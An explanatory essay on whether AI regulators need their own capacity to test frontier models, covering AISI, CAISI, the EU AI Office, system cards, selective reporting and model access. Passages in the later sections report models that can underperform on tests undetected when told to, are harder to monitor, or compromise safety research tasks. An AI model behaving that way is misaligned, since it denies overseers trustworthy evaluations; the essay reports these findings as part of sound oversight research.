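# The case that AI regulators must be able to test frontier models themselves

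## What it means for a regulator to test a model itself

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models. Before a release, the developer tests its own model and reports the tests, risks and precautions in a document called a system card. A government that wants to know whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network usually starts from that document. Many people who work on AI policy think oversight of the most capable models fails unless government staff can also run tests, probe safeguards and check developers' claims on their own. Sceptics answer that a government can get most of the benefit more cheaply by requiring disclosure and hiring outside experts. Much of the disagreement is about what testing a model involves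 and how much of it a government would have to do.

### The questions a test can answer

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals or filters on its answers. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Others give a model tasks on a simulated computer network, or have specialists try to get around its rules.

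The research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the range of questions that testing can address. Some are about capability, such as how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, and how capable they are of doing AI research or copying themselves without human help. Staff also ask how reliably the systems behave as their makers intend. This is a question about tendency, since a model may be able to deceive its user but rarely do so. Finally, they ask how well current safety features prevent misuse. A model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge and strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model that anyone can misuse.

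A chemistry test from October 2026 shows how questions about a model's capability and its behaviour arise together in practice. Scale AI built the benchmark, DualChem, in partnership with the US government's model-testing office. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 questions about procedures that might yield either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. More troublingly, models often recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway, and they did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low. A government with only the accuracy figure would not have learned how freely the models shared what they knew. Officials also want to know about "uplift",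 the help that a novice gets beyond what he or she already knows, and accuracy on written questions measures that only indirectly.

To run such tests, a government needs its own staff, computing power, tools and secure premises. Governments already do this kind of testing in other fields. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke drew a comparison with the US road safety agency, which puts dummies in vehicles and runs them into walls. Its researchers then analyse the data, share them with the public and set standards. AI is harder to test because a frontier model before release exists only on computers that the developer controls, whereas the agency can crash cars that anyone can buy. AI tests also go out of date quickly. A test that was difficult for last year's models may be trivial for this year's, while the agency does not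 need a new kind of wall each time cars improve.

### Who tests now

Developers do most of the testing, and outside evaluators, which belong to neither a developer nor a government, do some. The three government bodies that matter most differ a good deal in funding, staff and legal standing.

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares AISI with its American counterpart and notes that AISI has no regulatory powers. Companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily.

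The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. Congress gives the office $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million government loan that the office is spending over two years, for a 2026 total of about $15 million, and found that AISI had almost six times as much. It put AISI's staff at more than three times the American number. The office has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed one head in April 2026 after four days, his successor resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early November there was still no permanent head.

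This office has had three names, which makes the literature confusing. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explained that agencies were to write "Super Intelligence" on their websites and in reports and other official papers, but that the legal definition of AI stayed the same. The office seems to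 have been renamed in the four weeks after the order, since Wiley noted on 2 October that NIST was already updating its wording, and FedScoop called the centre "recently renamed" on 28 October. NIST's page about the centre is undated.

The centre's role does not appear to have changed with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 description of that role with "AI" changed to "SI". Most writing about the centre still calls it CAISI. Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. No statute sets out these duties,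 as Transformer pointed out, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government have to act on CAISI's findings.

The third body, the EU's AI Office, is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office may demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can do so solely for withholding access to a model. The Office has said that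 it prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those do not settle its concerns.

The EU AI Office's total headcount is a poor guide to how much testing it could do. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Commission told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Only a little over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds; she gave no budget figure. The European Commission lists six units, including one for robotics and one for innovation. Shortly before the powers took effect, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The research group Pour Demain thinks the planned growth is too slow. It has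 recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Legal power and testing experience have thus developed in different institutions. AISI appears to have the largest technical staff of the three but cannot order a company to do anything. The AI Office can seek a model's removal from the European market, and has a few dozen specialists to judge when it should. Strictly speaking, the claim that regulators must be able to test models is about bodies like the AI Office, though people who make it often have the British and American bodies in mind. In Britain and the United States, the claim is more loosely that whoever in government ends up making decisions about frontier models should be able to draw on public testers.

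### Where the claim comes from

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had recently co-founded Anthropic, made an early and influential case for the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that ordinary lawmaking struggles to keep pace with AI, so governments should invest in the capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Governments could then notice threats early and depend less on what companies chose to tell them. The proposal was broader than the claim that regulators must be able to test frontier models themselves, because it also covered the effects of systems already in use and the general state of research. Later writers have concentrated on testing the most capable models, if possible before release.

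The British government was the first to act on a narrower version of this argument, creating a body to test models but leaving the question of a regulator for later. In a speech in October 2023, days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. They did not always understand what their models might become capable of, he said, and they were competing to build the best models fastest, so governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only states had the legitimacy to keep their people safe. In the same speech he announced the institute that became AISI and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

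The argument has changed little since. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* warned against accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". By then the American government had moved somewhat in the other direction. President Trump had asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported.

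### The argument in six premises

People who defend in-house testing rarely lay out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has six premises.

1. Self-reported results cannot carry the weight that oversight puts on them. A self-reported result is one that the developer of the model has both produced and published. Readers see a score, and they may not see the settings behind it, the attempts that failed or the tests that the developer left out.

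2. Developers gain from good results. A model that looks safe can go on sale sooner and with fewer restrictions. The premise does not require anyone to lie. A company that stops looking for problems a week early, or picks the more flattering of two reasonable methods, will also publish results that are too good.

3. Tests wear out. Models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum, a condition known as saturation, or they pick up the answers in training. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test rather than the skill, and that governments therefore need tests of their own. Scale is in the business of building such tests, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

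4. Staff knowledge wears out. Someone who last worked closely with models two years ago learned the habits and weak points of systems that hardly anyone now uses.

5. Judging a test takes practice. Much of what a good evaluator knows is tacit knowledge, the sort of skill that people gain by doing a thing and cannot fully write down. An official who has never run an evaluation may not notice that a low score reflects a clumsy set-up and says little about the model.

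6. The public is owed a check that it can hold to account. Voters have no hold over a company's safety team, or over the consultants it hires. They have some hold over a public body, through ministers and legislatures.

These premises support different conclusions. Because developers gain from good results, somebody else should test their models, but that could be a university or a private laboratory. Because tests and knowledge go out of date, testing has to be continuous, whoever does it. The reasons for government to do the testing are accountability and the need for practice. An agency that buys all its testing from outside must still judge whether the work was good, and if people can learn to judge it only by doing such work, the agency needs some testers of its own.

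One objection to requiring regulators to test models themselves is that a well-read official with good advisers can judge a test without ever having run one, much as a judge in a patent case need not be a chemist. Another is that the public can get accountability in other ways, such as through private auditors that the state licenses and supervises. A draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI roughly that supervisory role, according to Transformer. A third objection is that public testers give the public a check only if they are free to report what they find. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, and some critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry.

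### Three strengths of the claim

The phrase "able to test" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides of the debate slide between them.

In the weakest version, a regulator must be able to understand tests. Its staff can read a system card, see what is missing and ask the developer questions that are hard to dodge. This takes a few experienced people, very little computing power and no access to the model. Most critics of in-house testing could accept this version.

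A stronger version of this position is that a regulator must be able to rerun tests and vary them. Its staff would run an existing evaluation on the model themselves, then change the wording, the tools or the time allowed to see whether the result holds. For this they need access to the model, software and money for computing. AISI already gives away many of its evaluation tools, including a software framework called Inspect, so an agency that starts late doesn't have to pay to build all of its own.

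In the strongest version, a regulator must be able to design new tests. It needs people who know how network attacks are carried out or pathogens are made, and premises secure enough to store what they write. It must also keep its questions secret, since a model may learn any test that becomes public. DualChem suggests that a government can share this work. The government chose chemistry, Scale built the questions with CAISI, and Fenkell said that the analysis and policy decisions had to remain with the government. It is harder to say from the outside whether CAISI could have built the benchmark alone, or could now tell if Scale had built it badly.

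The price rises steeply from one version to the next, as proposals for CAISI's budget show. One bill before Congress in mid-2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let it do slightly more of its current work, and do it slightly better. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the Trump administration's AI plan assigns to it, though these include standards and monitoring as well as tests. The most ambitious proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, calls for an enlarged centre with high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67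 million to $155 million a year to run. Britain's £66 million a year falls within that range of running costs.

The versions differ so much in cost that it matters which one the premises support, and the answer may vary by task. A regulator may only need to understand tests to find the gaps in a developer's report, but it may have to rerun a test to learn whether a low score reflects the model or how someone ran the test. A premise can also support one version without supporting the next. For example, the fact that developers gain from good results is a fair reason to repeat their tests, but not by itself a reason to design new ones.

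## Checking a developer's own test results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers two configurations of a new model: Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

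An official with no access to the model and no testers can still ask a good deal about that claim.

### Questions for a single claim

Test results can depend on which version of a model the developer tested. A developer saves many versions during training, including a "helpful-only" one that has no safeguards. A version that refuses dangerous questions may score low even if it knows the answers. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, a developer that reports results only for such versions makes its model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way round the refusals. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, and in another as having "no safeguards". A checker would want to know which description fits the model used in the weapons tests.

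The official should also ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to show its full ability. This work is called elicitation, and it involves tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts. A model with no web search and a small token budget (the amount of text it may process and produce in one attempt) can fail at a task that it would complete with web search and a larger budget. The number of attempts also matters. The research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen hacking tests for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and developers had counted success on them in different ways. Many scores were for a single attempt, but on one set of challenges OpenAI gave a model credit if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would have about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12, if the attempts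 are independent.

The official will find it harder to ask about what the developer left out. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card itself, and a reader cannot see a test that the company abandoned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". The official can at least request a list of every test the company ran on the model, including those missing from the card.

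Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI set their own thresholds. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's categories, and Anthropic decides whether a model has reached them. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if the company had raised them before it saw the score. By one of OpenAI's definitions, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and OpenAI decides how many systems are enough.

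Developers' cards answer such questions only in part. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which McCaslin had helped to write. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available. At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and no card met the other seven. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

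Those cards are now more than a year old, but a Norwegian review of Anthropic's June 2026 card, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found some of the same problems. Researchers at the institute's Centre for AI Security and Safety concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and thought Anthropic was the most open of the three on some points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies across the industry tend to disclose that they have evaluated capabilities and risks but give little detail on method. The average company scored 40 out of 100 on the index, well below the year before, according to Stanford University's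 *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

More complete documentation would not show that a developer's test is good, because a bad test can also be fully documented. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring how completely developers document their tests, warns that companies may present a high score as proof of a good test.

### How an honest report can mislead

The best-measured case of selective reporting comes from outside safety testing, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies and journalists closely follow the ranking based on these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies enter many unreleased variants in private and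 publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

To measure how much this helped, the researchers entered two identical copies of one small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a company that enters a model twice and keeps the better score is benefiting from luck. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true level. Slightly different variants give a company a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations also show gains, but its two main figures (about 100 points from ten variants, about 50 from twenty) are hard to reconcile,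 so the live experiment is better evidence. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site.

In a test for dangerous knowledge, a company may be tempted to report a low score instead of a high one, and if it has tried ten set-ups, it could report the lowest result. Singh and colleagues did not study safety tests, and nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. But a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot correct for the selection.

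Companies also leave out whole subjects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored how much detail developers and others had published about bias, privacy, energy use and similar subjects, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for these subjects but also counted developers' reports that didn't mention them. Their ten interviews with developers are better evidence. One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. The study left out biosecurity, where developers may feel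 more pressure to report.

Sometimes a company reports everything, but its test is too easy to show a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that asked for one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at troubleshooting laboratory work. SecureBio, which wrote the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, according to Reed and colleagues. OpenAI had stated which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 system card came out.

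Weak elicitation misleads in much the same way, since the card accurately reports a low score that reflects the testers' effort more than the model's ability. Even specialists find it hard to know when they have tried enough. Staff at the AI Security Institute admitted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by early 2025, that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to have found the most a determined attacker could get out of a model.

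A model tends to score higher on test questions it has already seen in training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. It improved little on other tasks. In a weapons test, this effect would tend to produce false alarms. It also makes comparisons between models unreliable. If an old model has seen the questions and a new one has not, the two may score alike, which would hide a real advance. Only the developer can search its training data for the questions, and Simula's researchers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details of this kind in its June card.

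Release dates make all of this worse, although outsiders can't easily prove that a company rushed. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's scores on a health test 19 days later because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anthropic corrected its June *System Card* (2026) two days after publication. The errors included the wrong model name on several figures and the wrong effort setting for one test. Both companies disclosed the changes, and the errors were minor. But a company might not correct a similar error in a weapons test until after the model was on sale.

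AISI partly protects its own testing from deadline pressure by having staff write and approve the test plan, along with a draft report, before they receive the model. A regulator with no testers could likewise ask developers for a dated plan, written before testing, that names the tests, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. This would make it harder for a company to reject a test as flawed just because it went badly.

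### The comparison with drug trials

Companies have tested their own products for far longer in medicine than in AI. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. A more recent paper, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. These differences are not necessarily all due to bias, because companies may also choose to fund trials of the products most likely to succeed.

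The reviewers could not trace the difference to sloppy methods, because the company studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets the treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can bias a study, such as how it frames the question and "spin" in the conclusions. A regulator that checks system cards against a list of good practices could miss similar biases.

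A weakness of this comparison is that Cochrane's clear finding is about benefits, whereas a weapons test is closer to a study of side effects. The reviewers had only four papers on harms, of very low quality, and the results were compatible with no bias.

Antidepressant trials are a closer parallel to withheld findings. American companies that want approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, so researchers can compare the complete record with what journals published. For older antidepressants, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA's reviewers judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated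 the comparison for four newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11 percent for the older drugs to 47 percent for the newer ones, after new rules on registering trials and reporting their results.

This gives some support to sceptics of in-house testing. The FDA's reviewers knew about the negative trials without rerunning them, because they had a legal right to all the results and the training to judge them. An AI regulator with similar powers and a few skilled reviewers would be much better placed than the public is now, though it would still see only the tests that the developer had thought to run.

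### What a clean report is worth

A made-up example shows how much these problems matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The developer's test finds the capability 60 percent of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm.

Now imagine 1,000 such models. The capability is present in 200 of them, and the test finds it in 120 and misses it in 80. The 800 harmless models all pass. A model with a clean report is therefore one of 880, of which 80 are dangerous, so the chance has fallen from 20 percent to about 9 percent. In symbols,

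P(dangerous | clean) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09.

If developers withhold half of their bad findings and publish clean reports instead, 60 more dangerous models join the group with clean reports. The chance that a model in that group is dangerous then falls only to about 15 percent, but a reader who does not know about the withholding will still believe it is 9 percent.

| What the regulator has | Dangerous models in the group | Remaining chance |
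|---|---|---|
| No report | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Clean report, all bad findings published | 80 of 880 | 9% |
| Clean report, half of bad findings withheld | 140 of 940 | 15% |
| Full reporting, plus a clean independent test | 32 of 832 | 4% |
| Full reporting, plus a clean copy of the first test | 80 of 880 | 9% |

The last two rows differ in how independent the second test is. If it is as good as the developer's test and fails for unrelated reasons, it will find 48 of the 80 dangerous models that the developer missed. An exact copy will miss the same 80. Most real second tests would fall somewhere in between, since testers tend to read the same papers and use the same software.

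In the same example, a second test would hardly be worth the money if the developer's test found the capability 90 percent of the time. An honest clean report would then already lower the chance that the model has it to about 2 percent. But nobody knows the detection rate of a real weapons test with much confidence, because nobody has a large set of models known to be dangerous to try it on.

### Whether Claude Mythos was overhyped

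People may also distrust a company that reports alarming results, because it may benefit from them. Customers want powerful models, and legislators listen to people who seem to be ahead. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected partners and launched Project Glasswing, an effort worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics answered that Anthropic was exaggerating. They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos on a range of hacking tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

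Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined the fifteen or so tests in that evidence, most of which measure the ability to exploit a known flaw, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Part of the disagreement arose because people were talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also so nearly saturated that they could not have shown a large difference between any two strong models. The gap became visible once testers, including AISI, had run the April version and harder tests had come out.

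The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited open-source program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the claims about Mythos were not just "hype" and that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear.

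A small research group answered much of the question without any official powers, which counts against the idea that only a government can check such a claim. But the group had to rely on other people's tests. Four sets of results accounted for much of Mythos's lead, including one from Anthropic's own benchmark and one from AISI. The answer also came nine weeks after the partners got the model. That may be soon enough for news reporting, but a government deciding whether to warn hospitals would have wanted the answer in April.

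### Admissions, penalties and reruns

People who trust self-reporting more point out that developers publish damaging findings, which a company would not do if it treated its card purely as advertising. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It then confirmed in the card that the model had reached that level, and added that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and, when told to try, could underperform on tests without being detected. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

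It is less clear how much these admissions prove. An admission shows that the company published one finding, but it is little evidence about whether the company published the others. Some admissions also harm a company less than they seem to, since customers can take "Critical" to mean that the model is very capable. And a company may disclose a problem without drawing attention to it. AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this in its June card, but Simula's researchers complained that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A careful reader can find a disclosure like this without any computing power.

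Developers also have a legal reason to be honest. California's legislature found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient" (quoted in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since 1 January 2026 according to *Silent Revision* (2026), forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Office can fine companies too. These penalties should deter lying, but they do much less about the errors described above, because most of those reports contained no false statement. The 59 percent that OpenAI published for o3, for example, was true. An authority that wants to punish a false result also has to show that it is false, and is likely to need somebody who can run the test unless someone inside the company talks.

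An outside rerun of the developer's tests would therefore help, but only up to a point. It would probably have caught the misconfigured health test, and it would expose a score that was only the luckiest of many runs. In the worked example, an honest rerun lowers the chance from 15 percent back to 9 by cancelling the effect of withheld findings. A law requiring companies to hand over every result would do the same if they obeyed it. Neither would lower the figure further, because both rely on the developer's questions, format and threshold. Repeating OpenAI's version of the virology test would have given about 59 percent for both models again.

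Getting from 9 percent to 4 requires a different test, written by someone who understands how the first one could fail. A regulator without testers can study the card, demand the full list of runs and pay for a rerun, but it will need an outside expert to write the new test. SecureBio, which is not part of any government, filled that role in the virology case. The weaknesses of self-reported results are therefore a strong argument for independent testing, but a weaker one for regulators doing the testing themselves.

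## Getting access to the model in time

A regulator with a better test still needs a model to run it on. The strongest American models are closed, which means they stay on their developers' computers even after release, so the developer decides what a tester can do and when testing can start.

### What each level of access reveals

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. The three wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The study covers only private evaluators, but a government regulator testing models has to ask developers for the same things.

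With black-box access, the lowest level, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer would, and gets only basic documentation. This is enough to check whether the model on sale refuses a dangerous request, but it is a poor way to find out why. The tester can try only a limited number of questions, has blind spots when choosing them, and may misjudge which feature of a question produced the answer.

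Grey-box access gives a tester a partial view inside the model. The tester may see the probabilities it gave to different possible words, or the raw reasoning it wrote before answering, and may read the developer's own test results. Some testers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. Fine-tuning is a useful test because someone who stole the model could use it to remove the model's refusals.

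White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), the training data and the company's internal findings. Hurel and colleagues think this level probably gives the most accurate picture of the risks. It would also let a tester check whether the model had seen the test questions in training.

Testers can work with a model's safeguards switched off at any level of access. They can question the unprotected version through the same interface that customers use, so the developer reveals little about how the model works. Removing the safeguards can matter more than seeing the weights, because refusals can hide information the model could provide. AISI can switch off developers' filters against hacking because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

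How much access a tester needs depends on the question. Measuring hacking ability takes a version of the model without safeguards and a large computing budget. To find the tests that a developer dropped, a tester needs the company's records, which a regulator without testers could also read.

### Invitations and legal rights

Hurel and colleagues report that AISI, which gets access only by invitation, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI lists collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A company can end such an arrangement or decline to offer its next model.

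At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped that agreed good practice could later inform formal technical standards. Such a standard might specify how a company should test its model, but would not by itself oblige the company to hand the model over.

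The American arrangement is also voluntary, but more elaborate. CAISI has testing agreements with developers, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a new framework for testing models' hacking ability. The White House finished the framework on time, by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

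Under the framework, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, national security agencies build a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach its threshold. The government then asks participating developers to provide such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A developer can offer less time or decline. Because the benchmark measures hacking ability, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not reach the threshold. Access also comes late, since a developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks by then, and AISI warned in its October post that risks now emerge during development.

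Article 92 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission require access to a model. Its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Its request must set a deadline and state the fine for refusing. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so a regulator with few or no testers could still use the power.

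The European power also has a timing problem. The Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, and the Office would normally ask for documents before the model itself, so Article 92 mainly lets it test models already on sale. The code of practice that accompanies the Act may give outside evaluators access earlier. Developers that sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including unprotected versions of their models where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues complain that the code does not define what access is appropriate.

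Voluntary partnerships tend to bring earlier access, while a legal power makes access harder to refuse. Defenders of the voluntary approach can add that a company under compulsion may hand over only what the law requires, whereas AISI got models with the filters off because companies trusted it. But voluntary access works only as long as everyone involved wants it to.

### The dispute over British testing

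In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Late that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible. The government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

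On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would not get to test these either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The reason, Politico reported on 24 September, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, that "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested several American models earlier in the year, so if the policy was that old, American reviews before September had presumably left time for British ones. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

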